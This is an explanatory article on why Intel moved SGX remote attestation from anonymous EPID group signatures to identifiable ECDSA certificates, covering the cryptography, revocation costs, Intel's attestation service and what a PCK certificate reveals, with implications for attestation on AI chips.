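# Why Intel replaced anonymous EPID attestation with identifiable ECDSA attestation, and what that suggests for AI chips

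## What Intel replaced, and when

Software Guard Extensions (SGX) is a feature of some Intel processors that isolates a region of memory, called an enclave, from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. Intel also built remote attestation, in which the processor sends a signed proof of what hardware and software the machine is running, so that someone far away can check that the isolation is real. SGX processors first signed these proofs with Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), a scheme in which many chips share one public key and a signature does not show which chip made it. Intel now uses the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA), an ordinary kind of digital signature, backed by a certificate for the individual machine. On 2 April 2025, Intel shut down the service that checked EPID signatures. Designers of attestation for AI chips face the same choice between a signature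 that identifies the chip and one that does not, and Intel is a large manufacturer that has tried both.

### A secret and a rented server

Suppose a company wants to process medical records on a server rented from a cloud provider. It keeps the records encrypted and wants to protect the key from the provider's staff and from anyone who breaks into the provider's systems. It withholds the key until the server proves that its processor is a genuine Intel part with SGX and that the enclave contains exactly the program the company wrote. The company and the enclave then set up an encrypted channel, and the company sends the key through it directly into the enclave, as Intel's *Strengthen Enclave Trust with Attestation* describes.

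Attestation involves three parties. Intel, the chip maker, vouches for the processor. The cloud provider is the platform owner, and the company is the verifier, which checks the proof and decides whether to trust it. *OPERA* (Chen, Zhang and Lai, 2019) traces the messages that passed between them under EPID, which begin before the company is involved. The server first sends Intel its Platform Provisioning ID (PPID), a lasting identifier unique to that machine, and the version of its trusted computing base, the parts on which its security depends. Intel places the machine in a group, which can hold millions of machines, with others of the same processor type and version. Intel and the machine then run a protocol that leaves the machine with its own private signing key.

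When the company asks for proof, its enclave passes 64 bytes to a second enclave, the quoting enclave, which carries Intel's signature. The 64 bytes might be a hash of the public key that the company will use to encrypt its secret. The quoting enclave then produces a quote, a signed statement that contains the 64 bytes, a fingerprint of the program in the company's enclave and the identity of whoever signed that program. It also encrypts the quote so that only Intel can read it, which means the company cannot check the signature itself. The company forwards the quote to the Intel Attestation Service (IAS), a web service that Intel ran, and bases its decision on the signed verdict it gets back.

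The company learns that the machine is genuine, which group it belongs to and what code it is running, but not which machine it is. The provider learns which program it is hosting and whose it is, but cannot see the data inside. Intel knows that the machine exists because it collects the PPID when it issues the signing key, but it cannot connect a later quote to that machine. It can see which developer is asking, possibly from what network address, which program is being checked, and the contents of the 64 bytes. Chen and colleagues objected that although EPID hid the machine, nothing hid the customer from Intel.

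### The privacy objection to device certificates

A much simpler design would not use groups. The manufacturer gives each device its own key pair and a certificate for the public key, and the device sends that certificate with every signature. In *Enhanced Privacy ID*, Brickell and Li (2009), two Intel security architects, granted that this design is secure as long as the device protects its private key, and that it scales to any number of devices. They objected to it on privacy grounds, because a verifier can use the repeated certificate to trace the device and everything the device has authenticated to.

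Being identifiable hardly matters for a rented server, because the company renting it already deals with the provider by name and the machine isn't tied to a particular person, as a PC usually is. In January 1999, Intel learned how PC buyers felt about being identified when it announced that its Pentium III chip would by default send a unique serial number to websites that requested it. Privacy groups called a boycott under the slogan "Big Brother Inside", and within hours Intel promised software that would turn the feature off by default, according to Associated Press' *Intel to Let Users Permanently Disable Tracking*. David Banisar of the Electronic Privacy Information Center objected that websites could still demand the number as a condition of entry.

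Intel dropped the serial number from its next chip in May 2000. The protests are often given as the cause, but this is less certain than most accounts suggest. The Register's *So farewell then, Intel PSN* (2000) reports that Intel answered "No" when asked whether they were. A spokesman said Intel dropped the number because security firms had not adopted it, though he conceded "an element of negativity" around it. Intel also said that better-suited technologies were emerging, and named those promoted by the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance, an industry consortium. The consortium's successor, the Trusted Computing Group, later standardised the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip for laptops and desktops. Cryptographers developed anonymous attestation for the TPM.

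*Direct Anonymous Attestation Explained* (Camenisch, 2007) describes several unsatisfactory alternatives to direct anonymous attestation. If each TPM signs with its own certified key, anyone can link all of its owner's transactions by that key. If every TPM holds the same secret key, no one can tell the chips apart, but an attacker who extracts and publishes the key makes fakes indistinguishable from real chips everywhere. The Trusted Computing Group's first solution was a go-between called a privacy certification authority, which knew each chip's permanent key and certified a second key for use with verifiers. The authority had to take part in every transaction, yet be as secure as one that normally works offline. Worse, if it colluded with a verifier or its records leaked, the verifier could still identify the chip.

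*Direct Anonymous Attestation* (Brickell, Camenisch and Chen, 2004) removed the go-between. In its scheme, known as DAA, each TPM holds its own secret key and a credential for it from the issuer, who never learns the key. The TPM proves to the verifier that it has a valid credential without showing it. The proof is a group signature, which any one of many members could have made. Unusually for a group signature, nobody can open it to find the signer, not even the issuer. The Trusted Computing Group put DAA into version 1.2 of the TPM specification.

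If DAA signatures were fully unlinkable, verifiers could reject a stolen key only once they had a copy of it, so a thief who kept the key secret could go on using it. *Enhanced Privacy ID* (Brickell and Li, 2007) extended DAA to fix this. The resulting scheme, EPID, lets a revocation manager ban a key using a signature the key has made, without knowing the key or which chip holds it. It would have been easier to let the manager unmask signers, as many group signature schemes do, but Brickell and Li rejected this because it would have allowed someone to trace users without their knowledge. So by 2007 Intel's cryptographers had twice considered identifiable attestation and rejected it on privacy grounds. The uses they proposed fit that choice: proving to a bank that a customer's computer is secure, proving to a media server that a player will protect its decryption keys, and proving that a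 driving licence is valid without revealing whose it is.

### From EPID to ECDSA, 2007 to 2026

Intel circulated the EPID paper in August 2007, ahead of a workshop that October. SGX reached the market eight years later. In *Software Guard Extensions on Specific Skylake CPUs Only*, Cutress reported on 5 October 2015 that only some of Intel's new Skylake processors had the feature enabled. According to Williamson, in *Intel to Enable SGX on Latest Batch of Skylake CPUs*, the enabled versions were due from 26 October and covered Core i5 and i7 chips and the Xeon E3-1200 v5, an entry-level part for servers and workstations.

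In March 2016 Intel published a paper on how it delivered EPID keys to these machines, and said that its attestation service, IAS, was available to all SGX developers; Firmware Security's *Intel SGX* (2016) reproduces the announcement. Intel described IAS as a public web service for "client-based privacy focused usages on PCs or workstations". DAA had removed the need for a central authority to take part in every transaction, and IAS brought one back. IAS could not identify the chip, but nobody could verify an attestation while the service was down. EPID did not require this, since anyone with the group's public key and the revocation lists can check a signature.

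In December 2018, Intel's *An update on 3rd Party Attestation* introduced the alternative to EPID attestation, the Data Center Attestation Primitives (DCAP). DCAP is a set of software components, with a service for fetching certificates, that customers could use to build their own attestation services. Its quotes carry ECDSA signatures. DCAP also required a new processor feature, Flexible Launch Control, which lets the platform's owner rather than Intel decide which enclaves may start and which of them may read the PPID. Intel had previously controlled launching partly to prevent abuse of that identifier where privacy mattered. DCAP made the platform's owner responsible for protecting it.

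Intel supported both systems for a while. Its Linux software for SGX gained ECDSA attestation in version 2.5 and, one version later, handled both kinds of quote through the same interfaces. In April 2021, Intel launched the 3rd-generation Xeon Scalable processors, code-named Ice Lake (WWT, *Harness the Power of Information With Performance Made Flexible*, 2021). These large data-centre chips were the first in their line to have SGX, and they did not support EPID. An Intel fellow told CRN that the company was bringing SGX to this line "in a much bigger way" (*Intel Xeon Ice Lake CPUs To Get SGX With Expanded Security Features*). Intel confirmed in a support note that all later Scalable processors would also lack EPID, and warned customers that IAS could not verify these processors' quotes. Meanwhile, Intel was removing SGX from its PC processors. On Intel's support forum, a customer writing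 as Virgil2019 remarked that the 11th-generation processors no longer had it, and Intel's support staff replied that server processors still did.

Intel then wound down the old system. It limited access to the IAS development environment as of 29 September 2024 and told remaining users to plan for the end of the whole service the following spring. On 2 April 2025 it discontinued IAS, including every version of its programming interface. In the closure notice, Intel directed users to either DCAP or Intel Tiber Trust Authority, a hosted attestation service. DCAP depends on Flexible Launch Control, which early Skylake machines lack, so their owners had to buy another processor to migrate.

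Intel removed the EPID code last. Its release notes of 5 March 2026 list EPID attestation among the functions removed from version 2.28 of its SGX software for Linux (Intel, 2026). Intel no longer distributes the enclaves that obtained EPID keys and signed EPID quotes. It has also removed the EPID simulation library from the developer kit, so programmers cannot simulate EPID attestation with Intel's current tools.

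### Three changes that came together

On Skylake PCs in 2015, the attestation signature hid the platform's identity, only Intel could check the quote, and the buyers were mostly desktop and laptop users. On Ice Lake servers in 2021, the signature identified the platform, customers could check the quote themselves, and the buyers were data centres. Comparing these two machines alone doesn't show which change led to the others, so it doesn't establish that data centres need identifiable signatures or that customers cannot verify anonymous ones.

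Intel could have combined the type of signature, the verifier and the market differently, and for some years it did on some products. Anonymous signatures don't require Intel to do the verifying. Chen and colleagues built a working system in which customers verified EPID signatures directly. An enclave that anyone could run issued the anonymous keys, and it had to contact IAS only periodically, perhaps once a day, to renew its own credentials. Identifiable signatures don't require Intel to stop verifying, either. In 2018 Intel said it had no plans to run a verification service for the new quotes, but it now sells one, Trust Authority, to users of a platform that now supports only ECDSA. The markets also overlapped. Every Xeon E server chip with SGX could use EPID, according to the same support note that announced EPID's absence from the Scalable line, and Intel listed 8th-generation and newer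 Core processors, which are PC chips, among those that could use ECDSA attestation if they had Flexible Launch Control.

So the coincidence of dates settles nothing, and the causes need separate evidence. There are three candidates.

- Data-centre customers wanted to verify quotes themselves, without calling on a service run by Intel, and ECDSA with ordinary certificates was the convenient way to let them.
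- Anonymous keys were hard to revoke, because a verifier that cannot tell one signer from another has trouble shutting out a single compromised machine.
- The PCs for which Intel had designed anonymity left the SGX product line, and the servers that remained had owners with little use for it.

These explanations have different implications for AI chips. Trouble with revocation would affect an anonymous scheme on any hardware, but low demand for anonymity would not be a problem if the owners of AI chips want it.

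## How EPID proved a chip genuine without naming it

Brickell and Li moved EPID from RSA arithmetic to elliptic curves in *Enhanced Privacy ID from Bilinear Pairing for Hardware Authentication and Attestation* (2010). This cut the private key from 670 bytes to 129 and the signature from 2,800 bytes to 257, and improved security. The smaller key suited hardware, which typically has little secure storage. SGX used a scheme of this family. Aumasson and Merino analysed Intel's signing software in *SGX Secure Enclaves in Practice* (2016) and found the same mathematics, although Intel had not documented the exact version.

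### Issuing a key the issuer never sees

EPID relies on a calculation that is easy to do but infeasible to reverse. Anyone who knows a secret 256-bit number f can quickly raise B, an element of a suitable mathematical group, to the power f, but someone who sees only B and the result, B^f, cannot work out f.

The issuer, which for SGX was Intel, first picks a secret number γ. It publishes w = g₂^γ, along with fixed elements g₁, g₂, h₁ and h₂ and a function e, called a pairing. Together these form the group public key, which is the only key a verifier needs to check signatures, however many chips the group has. The pairing takes two elements and satisfies e(u^a, v^b) = e(u, v)^(ab), so an exponent can move from one element to the other. This lets a chip or a verifier check an equation that involves γ while knowing only w.

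When a chip joins the group, it builds its private key together with the issuer:

1. The chip picks random numbers f and y′ and sends the issuer C = h₁^f · h₂^y′. It also proves that it knows the two numbers, without disclosing them.
2. The issuer picks random numbers x and y″, computes A = (g₁ · C · h₂^y″)^(1/(x+γ)), and sends A, x and y″ to the chip.
3. The chip computes y = y′ + y″ and checks that e(A, w · g₂^x) = e(g₁ · h₁^f · h₂^y, g₂).

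The check works because w · g₂^x equals g₂^(γ+x). The pairing lets the exponent γ + x move across to A, where it cancels the root that the issuer took. The chip's private key now consists of a secret, f, and a certificate for that secret, (A, x, y), which only someone who knows γ can make. Brickell and Li showed that anyone who could forge signatures could also solve the strong Diffie–Hellman problem, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. Their argument treats the scheme's hash function as perfectly random, a common idealisation.

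The issuer knows which chip it is dealing with and can keep C, A, x and y″ on file, but it cannot work out f. For every possible f, some y′ gives the same C, so even unlimited computing power would not narrow down f.

This protection exists only if the chip chooses f itself, because an issuer that generates the private keys knows every secret, at least when it creates them. For devices outside SGX, Intel offered to have its key-generation subsidiary produce the keys in bulk, and manufacturers then fused one into each device.

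### Signing and verifying

To sign a message, the chip picks a random base B and computes K = B^f. The pair (B, K) is a one-time pseudonym. The chip also disguises its certificate by picking a random number a and computing T = A · h₂^a. Any other chip's A could have produced the same T with a different a, so nobody can tell from T whose certificate was used.

The chip then proves that it knows the f for which K = B^f, and that T disguises a genuine certificate for that same f. The proof is zero-knowledge, meaning that it reveals nothing except that these two claims are true. If f could differ between them, a chip could use a different exponent in K each time and evade the revocation lists, which rely on K.

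In the part of the proof about K, the chip shows that it knows f without revealing it. The chip picks a random number r and computes R = B^r. It hashes R together with the message, B, K, T, the group public key and a value similar to R for the certificate. The hash is a number c, which the chip uses to compute s = r + c·f. The signature contains c and s but not r or f.

The verifier computes B^s · K^(−c). If the signer knew f, this equals B^(r+cf) · B^(−cf), which simplifies to B^r, or R. Hashing R with the same inputs then gives c again, so the signature passes. A signer who did not know f would have to find an s that fits c, but c depends on an R chosen beforehand. The chip uses each r only once, so s reveals nothing about f.

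The proof about T follows the same pattern, using pairings, and the verifier checks it against w. Changing the message changes the hash, so nobody can reuse the proof for a different message.

### Why the issuer cannot open a signature

An EPID signature masks every item in the issuer's records of who joined, so the issuer can't identify the signer by comparing the two. The random number a hides A, other random numbers hide x, and K depends on f, which the issuer never learned.

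The issuer also cannot tell that two signatures came from the same chip. If one contains (B₁, B₁^f) and the other (B₂, B₂^f), the issuer would have to recognise that the two pairs share an exponent. This is the decisional Diffie–Hellman problem, and Brickell and Li require a mathematical group in which it is infeasible to solve.

EPID's definition of anonymity uses a game in which the attacker plays the issuer and holds its secret key, γ. Chips join the attacker's group and sign whatever messages it chooses. The attacker then names two chips, receives a signature from one of them and guesses which one made it. The scheme is anonymous if no attacker with a feasible amount of computing power can guess noticeably better than chance. The rules forbid the attacker from obtaining either chip's private key or putting a signature from either chip on the revocation list, which are the two ways a real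 chip loses its anonymity.

*Anonymous Attestation Using the Strong Diffie Hellman Assumption Revisited* (Camenisch, Drijvers and Lehmann, 2016) found flaws in the security proofs of several attestation schemes that rest on the strong Diffie–Hellman assumption. A flawed proof does not by itself provide an attack, and the paper also presented a new scheme of this type with a proof of security. The new scheme supports revocation by signature, so the flaws were in particular constructions rather than in the idea of anonymous signatures that a manager can revoke.

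### Revoking a key without knowing whose it is

If an attacker extracts a chip's private key and publishes it, the revocation manager, which for SGX was also Intel, confirms that the key is genuine and adds its secret, fᵢ, to the private-key revocation list. When a signature arrives, the verifier computes B^fᵢ for each entry and compares the result with K. If they match, the listed key made the signature.

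The verifier does this check without the chip and can recheck old signatures whenever the list grows. A revoked chip therefore loses its anonymity retroactively, because anyone with the list can pick out everything it has signed. Brickell and Li intended this as a penalty, and argued that a manager could not use it against an intact chip because the manager would not know f.

Swami (2017), in *Intel SGX Remote Attestation is not sufficient*, questioned whether Intel really lacked that knowledge. When an SGX machine joined its group, it sent Intel an encrypted backup of its EPID private key in case it lost its own copy. The backup's encryption key was derived from two secrets in the processor. Intel kept a copy of one and claimed not to keep the other. Swami could not establish how Intel generated the second secret, and advised readers to assume that Intel knew the EPID keys. He had no evidence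 that Intel could decrypt the backups, but anonymity towards Intel depended on how Intel handled the second secret during manufacturing, as well as on EPID's mathematics.

The manager may also have less evidence than a published key. Brickell and Li imagine a server that sends a content-protection key to any device with a valid EPID signature. An attacker extracts one EPID key, uses it to obtain a content key, and builds the content key into software for copying films, but never publishes the EPID key. Investigators who take the software apart can trace the content key to the signature that obtained it. This gives them a suspect pair (Bᵢ, Kᵢ), but not the exponent used to compute it.

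A verifier cannot tell by itself whether the key behind this pair also made a new signature (B, K). It would have to detect that the two pairs share an exponent, and a verifier that could do that could link any two signatures, so EPID would not be anonymous. Only the signer can tell, because it knows f. The manager therefore puts the suspect pair on the signature revocation list, and every chip that signs afterwards must prove that Kᵢ ≠ Bᵢ^f for each entry (Bᵢ, Kᵢ).

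Brickell and Li borrowed a proof of this kind from the cryptographers Camenisch and Shoup, and Swami reports that SGX used it too. The chip picks a random non-zero number z and computes D = (Bᵢ^f / Kᵢ)^z. If the chip's key made the listed signature, then Bᵢ^f = Kᵢ, so D is 1 whatever z is. Otherwise D is a random element other than 1, which reveals nothing about f. The chip sends D with a proof that it used the same f as in K, and the verifier rejects the signature if D is 1.

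The chip therefore needs the current list before it signs, so the verifier has to send the latest version with its request. The chip's proofs are part of the signature, and nobody else can add one later. A signature made yesterday contains no proof about an entry that the manager added today, so the verifier cannot recheck old signatures against a newer signature list, although it can recheck them against a newer private-key list.

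Sending revocation lists to chips makes it possible to trace them. A dishonest verifier could make up a list containing one old signature and ask a chip to sign. If the chip could not complete the proof, the verifier would know that it had made the old signature. *Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID)*, a set of slides by Brickell and Li, describes a safeguard in which the revocation authority signs the list and the chip checks that signature before responding. The authority could still list a signature to trace someone, but not without the chip detecting the match. The chip's built-in policy would determine whether and when it told its owner.

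### What the lists cost

Most of the computation in EPID is exponentiation, which means raising an element to a large power. A chip needs four exponentiations to sign, and a verifier needs three, plus one pairing, to check the signature. Each entry on the private-key list adds one exponentiation for the verifier and none for the chip. Each entry on the signature list adds three for the chip and two for the verifier. If the chip combines its proofs into a batch, each entry adds only two for the chip and one for the verifier. The table gives the total number of exponentiations when one list has entries and the other is empty, with the batched figures in brackets.

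| Entries | Chip, signature list | Verifier, signature list | Verifier, private-key list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 34 (24) | 23 (13) | 13 |
| 1,000 | 3,004 (2,004) | 2,003 (1,003) | 1,003 |

In their slides, Brickell and Li put signing at under 20 milliseconds, plus under 10 for each listed signature. At those upper limits, signing takes about an eighth of a second with a list of ten and about ten seconds with a list of 1,000. The chip can do almost all of this work before it knows the message, but only once it has the list. Each entry also makes the signature longer.

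A single stolen key can account for many entries. Listing one pair is enough to block a key, but the thief can keep signing until the manager does so. By then the manager may have many suspect signatures and no way to tell which came from the same key, because the signatures are unlinkable. Swami pointed out that the manager then has to list them all.

Brickell and Li accepted these drawbacks because they expected revocation to be rare. EPID authenticates a device, not its owner, so a manager would revoke a key only if someone had extracted it, and not if the device had merely been stolen. They reasoned that extracting a hardware-protected key would require a physical attack, and that such attacks do not scale. They called EPID efficient "if revocation list is small", and assumed a list of ten signatures when they compared its speed with a rival scheme's. An attack that extracted keys through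 software would undermine this reasoning, since an attacker could easily repeat it on many machines.

Dividing chips into groups keeps the lists short, because a chip has to prove only that it didn't make the suspect signatures listed for its own group. Suppose the manager lists one signature for every 100,000 chips. A single group of 100 million chips would have a list of 1,000 signatures, and a chip would need 3,004 exponentiations to sign. In groups of a million, the average list would have ten signatures, and signing would take 34 exponentiations. In groups of 10,000, about nine groups in ten would have an empty list, and their chips would need only four exponentiations to sign.

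However, the verifier always learns which group the signer belongs to, so smaller groups mean less privacy. In this example, the anonymity set, the devices among which the signer can't be identified, shrinks from 100 million chips to 10,000. SGX groups contained millions of machines, which provided plenty of anonymity, but a successful attack on one processor type could leave a single group with a long revocation list.

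The slides suggest that if a list gets too long, a chip can prove to the issuer that it is not on the list and then join a new group. Each chip would then have to work through the long list only once more. The issuer would probably require each chip to use a lasting pseudonym for the move, to guard against stolen keys that nobody had yet discovered.

### One quote through Intel's service

The company that rents a server for its medical records first registers with Intel as a service provider and receives an ID. When it asks the server for an attestation, the server replies with the number of its EPID group. The company sends that number to IAS and gets back the group's signature revocation list, or an empty reply if the group has none. It passes the list to the server, whose quoting enclave signs the quote. Aumasson and Merino found a separate routine in that enclave that generates the proofs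 about listed signatures.

The quoting enclave then encrypts the signature but leaves the rest of the quote readable, including the group number and the fingerprint of the company's program. According to Aumasson and Merino, it encrypts the signature with a fresh symmetric key and then encrypts that key with an RSA public key. Only Intel can decrypt the signature, whereas for other EPID devices Intel's toolkit let service providers build their own verifiers. Swami objected that the company had to take Intel's word for the result. If Intel lied about a signature, by choice or because a third party compelled it to, it could help someone impersonate an enclave.

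The company sends the quote to IAS and can include a random value to ensure that the answer is fresh. IAS decrypts the signature, verifies it and checks three revocation lists: the private-key list, the signature list and a group list, which is not in the 2010 scheme and lets Intel revoke a whole group. IAS then returns a signed report with a status. Intel's specification for version 3 of the service defines the first eight statuses below, and Intel added the last two by version 5.

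| Status | Meaning | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| OK | The signature is valid and the platform is up to date | Accept the platform |
| SIGNATURE_INVALID | The signature fails verification | Reject the quote |
| GROUP_REVOKED | Intel has revoked the whole group | Reject the quote |
| SIGNATURE_REVOKED | The key made a signature that is on the list | Reject the quote |
| KEY_REVOKED | The key itself is on the list | Reject the quote |
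| SIGRL_VERSION_MISMATCH | The platform did not sign against the newest signature list | Fetch the list and try again; reject if this keeps failing |
| GROUP_OUT_OF_DATE | The signature is valid but the trusted computing base is outdated | Decide whether to trust it |
| CONFIGURATION_NEEDED | The signature is valid but the platform may need further configuration | Decide whether to trust it |
| SW_HARDENING_NEEDED | The signature is valid but the enclave may need extra protection in its software | Assess the risk |
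| CONFIGURATION_AND_SW_HARDENING_NEEDED | Both of the two preceding conditions apply | Assess the risk |

IAS checks only the platform, so after an OK the company must still check the fingerprint to make sure the enclave contains the company's program.

SIGRL_VERSION_MISMATCH results from the way EPID revokes suspect signatures. If Intel publishes a new revocation list after the company has fetched the old one but before the server has signed, the server's signature lacks a proof about the new entries. Intel's *What Is the Purpose of Retrieving the Signature Revocation List (SigRL)* warns that even a valid platform will fail if it signs against an empty or altered list when its group has revoked members. IAS cannot make an exception for an honest chip with an old list, because an attacker with a stolen key could leave out the same proof to evade the new list. Normally, the company can store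 the list and reuse it until it sees this status, which saves one of its two calls to Intel.

GROUP_OUT_OF_DATE means that a machine has missed a security update. Intel can tell this from the machine's group number because it grouped machines by processor type and version. When Intel declares a version outdated, every machine in the group gets this status until it updates and joins a newer group. Intel does not treat these machines as compromised. The report lists the relevant security advisories and includes data that the server can use to find out what it needs to update. The company checking the server decides whether to keep trusting it.

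Revoking a group is much harsher. All its members share one public key, so the honest chips fail along with the compromised ones.

### Linkable and unlinkable signatures

SGX customers could choose how anonymous the chips they checked would be. At registration, Intel asked them to pick either random-base signatures, which the specifications call unlinkable, or name-base signatures, which they call linkable. IAS rejected a quote as a bad request if its signature wasn't the type the customer had picked.

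With a random base, K changes every time. With a name base, the chip derives B from the verifier's name, so B and K = B^f stay the same. For linkable quotes, IAS includes B and K in its report as a pseudonym. The company in the example could use it to tell whether two quotes came from the same server, or to count the servers it was renting, but not to find out which physical machines they were. Another customer would see a different B and K for the same chip, and the two customers could not match their records without solving the decisional Diffie–Hellman problem. The pseudonym changes whenever the chip joins a new group, because the chip then picks a new f.

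In their slides, Brickell and Li recommend using a name base when a device registers for an account. With random bases, a thief could use one extracted key to open many accounts at the same institution, and each would appear to belong to a different device. They suggest that a bank could keep its name base permanently, while a video service could change its base daily, which would stop two devices from using the same stolen key on the same day.

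Revocation also takes little computation with a name base. A verifier that distrusts a pseudonym can look for the same K in later signatures, with no exponentiations and no proof from the chip. But the verifier cannot pass the ban on to another that uses a different name base, as Brickell and Li noted in 2007. They added that privacy advocates disliked name bases because they let a verifier link a device's transactions.

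Swami went further and argued that SGX signatures were never unlinkable, because the name from which the chip derives its base always begins with the customer's ID. Intel's specifications do put this ID in the first 16 bytes of a 32-byte field, but a fresh random value in the other 16 bytes is enough to produce a new base each time. The ID shows that two quotes were meant for the same customer, not that they came from the same chip.

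## How ECDSA attestation identifies the platform

An ECDSA quote relies on a chain of ordinary signatures from Intel's root certificate to the customer's enclave, with no group key or zero-knowledge proof. The company with the medical records can therefore check the server's quote on its own computer. But one certificate in the chain belongs to a single machine, so the company also learns which server it is dealing with.

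### From the processor's root keys to the quote

Sharemind's *Intel SGX® Remote Attestation*, part of the documentation for a data-processing product built on SGX, traces the chain back to a root provisioning key. Each processor has its own, and Intel keeps a copy. The processor also holds other root key material that Intel does not know. Enclaves cannot read these secrets directly. They can only request keys that the processor derives from the secrets and the identity of the enclave's signer.

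The server builds up to a quote in four steps:

1. The Provisioning Certification Enclave (PCE), which Intel signs, obtains a key derived from the root provisioning key. This is the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), an ECDSA signing key. An enclave with a different signer would get a different key, so only Intel's enclave can use the PCK.
2. The quoting enclave derives a second ECDSA key pair, the attestation key, from its seal key, the kind of key with which an enclave encrypts data for its own later use.
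3. The processor produces a report that identifies the quoting enclave and contains a hash of the attestation public key. The PCE signs this report with the PCK.
4. The company's enclave passes the quoting enclave a similar report about itself, and the quoting enclave signs it with the attestation key.

The quote contains the signed report on the company's enclave, the attestation public key, the signed report on the quoting enclave and usually Intel's certificate for the PCK.

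Intel can certify the PCK of a single-processor machine because it can compute the same key from its copy of the root provisioning key. It publishes only the public half, but it has to derive the private half first, so in principle it could sign as that machine's PCE. EPID was designed to keep the signing secret from its issuer. This difference gives Intel little extra power to deceive customers, since it also runs the root certificate authority and could certify a key it generated itself. Intel does not hold the attestation key, which, according to Sharemind, only the quoting enclave has.

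Servers with several processors need keys that all the processors share. As Intel explains in its guide to these servers, the processors generate the keys when someone assembles the server, so Intel initially has no copy. The server encrypts the keys and sends them to Intel's registration service, which confirms that every processor is genuine and derives the PCK. If the owner registers the server directly, Intel stores the keys for later certificates. If the owner sends them only as part of a certificate request, Intel discards them after deriving the PCK but keeps some data about the platform. Either way, Intel cannot unseal an enclave's data with these keys alone, because sealing also uses another value unique to the platform.

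### What the certificate contains

A PCK certificate follows X.509, the standard certificate format that websites also use. Every PCK certificate has the same subject name, "Intel SGX PCK Certificate", and lists Intel's address in Santa Clara. The details that identify the platform are in other fields, which Intel (2020) specifies.

| Field | Contents | Singles out a machine? |
|---|---|---|
| PPID | A 16-byte identifier that does not depend on the security level | Yes |
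| Platform Instance ID | A 16-byte identifier, only for multi-processor servers | Yes |
| Public key | The public half of the PCK for one security level | Yes, at that level |
| Serial number | The number by which a revocation list refers to the certificate | Yes, through the certificate |
| Security versions | The versions of 16 hardware and firmware components and of the PCE | No |
| FMSPC | The processor's family, model, stepping, platform type and any custom variant | No |
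| PCE-ID and SGX type | The PCE in use and the kind of memory protection | No |
| Configuration | Whether the owner can add processors, whether Intel stores the platform's keys, and whether simultaneous multithreading is on; only for multi-processor servers | No |

Intel issues a separate certificate for each security level, each valid for about seven years. When the provider installs a security update, the server gets a new PCK and needs a new certificate, but the PPID stays the same, so a customer can still recognise the server. Under EPID, even a linkable pseudonym would have changed.

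### Linking quotes without the certificate

The company could still match two quotes if their certificates were removed, because both contain the attestation public key. The quoting enclave derives this key afresh each time instead of storing it. According to Intel (2025), the key stays the same until a security update changes the version of the processor's trusted computing base, the PCE or the quoting enclave.

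The quote's header also contains a 16-byte identifier called the QE_ID. The quoting enclave derives it from a seal key with the version numbers set to zero, so it stays the same after updates that replace the attestation key. The quoting enclave signs the header with the attestation key, so the provider cannot erase the QE_ID without invalidating the quote.

The owner can change the QE_ID by wiping the memory of the BIOS, the machine's start-up firmware. The QE_ID comes from a seal key, and seal keys depend on a BIOS value that the wipe changes. Intel designed the QE_ID this way so that it would not be a permanent hardware identifier. The wipe also changes the attestation key, which comes from the same kind of seal key, and enclaves lose access to the data they sealed earlier. On a single-processor server, the wipe does not change the PPID, because Intel has to recognise the PPID when it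 issues certificates.

ECDSA attestation is also more revealing than EPID's linkable mode, because every customer sees the same QE_ID and attestation key. Two customers could compare records and find that they had used the same server.

When a server has no certificate available, its quoting enclave puts an encrypted PPID in the quote instead. The encryption hides the PPID from anyone who only relays or intercepts the quote, but not from Intel's certificate service, which accepts encrypted PPIDs and returns certificates. A customer who verifies the quote also learns the PPID, because verification requires the certificate, which contains the PPID in plain form. For a single-processor server, anyone with an access key from Intel can request that certificate, and Intel gives access keys to holders of a free developer account. Intel's verification software doesn't accept the encrypted form. Encrypted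 PPIDs are mainly useful during deployment, when the provider collects them from its servers and exchanges them for certificates.

### Who controls access to the identifier

The PCE provides certification data only to enclaves with a permission called the provisioning attribute. Flexible Launch Control lets the platform's owner decide which enclaves get this permission. It adds processor registers in which the owner can name a launch authority other than Intel. The owner can also let enclaves start without a launch token.

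On Linux, the system administrator therefore controls access to the PPID. By default, Intel's own driver grants the attribute to Intel's PCE and quoting enclave. An administrator can extend it to other enclaves with one command that adds a user to a group. A cloud provider loses little privacy this way, since it already knows its own machines. But on a personal computer, a program with the permission could obtain an identifier that the user cannot reset.

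Flexible Launch Control also creates a risk for the customer. A dishonest provider could write its own quoting enclave, give it the provisioning attribute and have the PCE certify its attestation key. That enclave could then sign false statements with a key that chains back to Intel. The customer has to rule this out when it checks the quote.

### Checking one quote

Besides the quote, the company needs Intel's root certificate and several signed files, which Intel calls collateral. These are the certificate revocation lists (CRLs), information about security levels, and the expected identity of the quoting enclave. The company can run Intel's verification software on a machine without SGX, or inside an enclave so that another enclave can confirm that the result is authentic.

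The company first checks the signatures. Intel's root certificate authority certifies two intermediate authorities, one for single-processor machines and one for multi-processor servers. The company uses the relevant authority's key to verify the PCK certificate, then uses the PCK to verify the report on the quoting enclave. It hashes the attestation public key, along with any extra data from the quoting enclave, and checks that the result matches the hash in that report. It then uses the attestation key to verify the header and the report on its own enclave.

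Next, the company checks for revoked certificates. Each authority signs a CRL that contains the serial numbers of the certificates it has revoked, along with the list's issue date and the date of its next update. The root authority's list covers the intermediate authorities, and each intermediate authority's list covers the PCK certificates it has issued. The company only has to look for a serial number, so a long list adds no work for the chip. The company can also recheck an old quote against a new list, which EPID did not allow for revocation by signature. Since each security level has its own certificate, Intel must list all of a machine's certificates to exclude the machine completely.

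The company then checks whether the server is up to date. It uses the FMSPC in the certificate to find the right TCB Info, a file in which Intel lists the security levels for one type of platform, newest first. It looks for the first level at which every version number in the certificate is at least as high as the corresponding number in the file, so a single outdated component can put the server at a lower level.

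In a sample file from Intel, two levels require identical versions of the 16 components but different versions of the PCE:

| PCE version in the certificate, if the 16 components match | Result |
|---|---|
| 11 or higher | Up to date |
| 5 to 10 | Out of date |
| 4 or lower | No matching level, so unsupported |

The provider cannot get a better result by swapping in a certificate for a newer level, because the signature has to match the PCK for that level. The PCE cannot derive that key until the server has the update.

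The company checks the quoting enclave to guard against a dishonest provider. It compares the enclave's signer, product number and version with values that Intel has signed. If the provider wrote the quoting enclave, the signer will not match, even though every signature in the chain is valid. A customer may choose to trust a quoting enclave from someone other than Intel, but then needs its own reference values.

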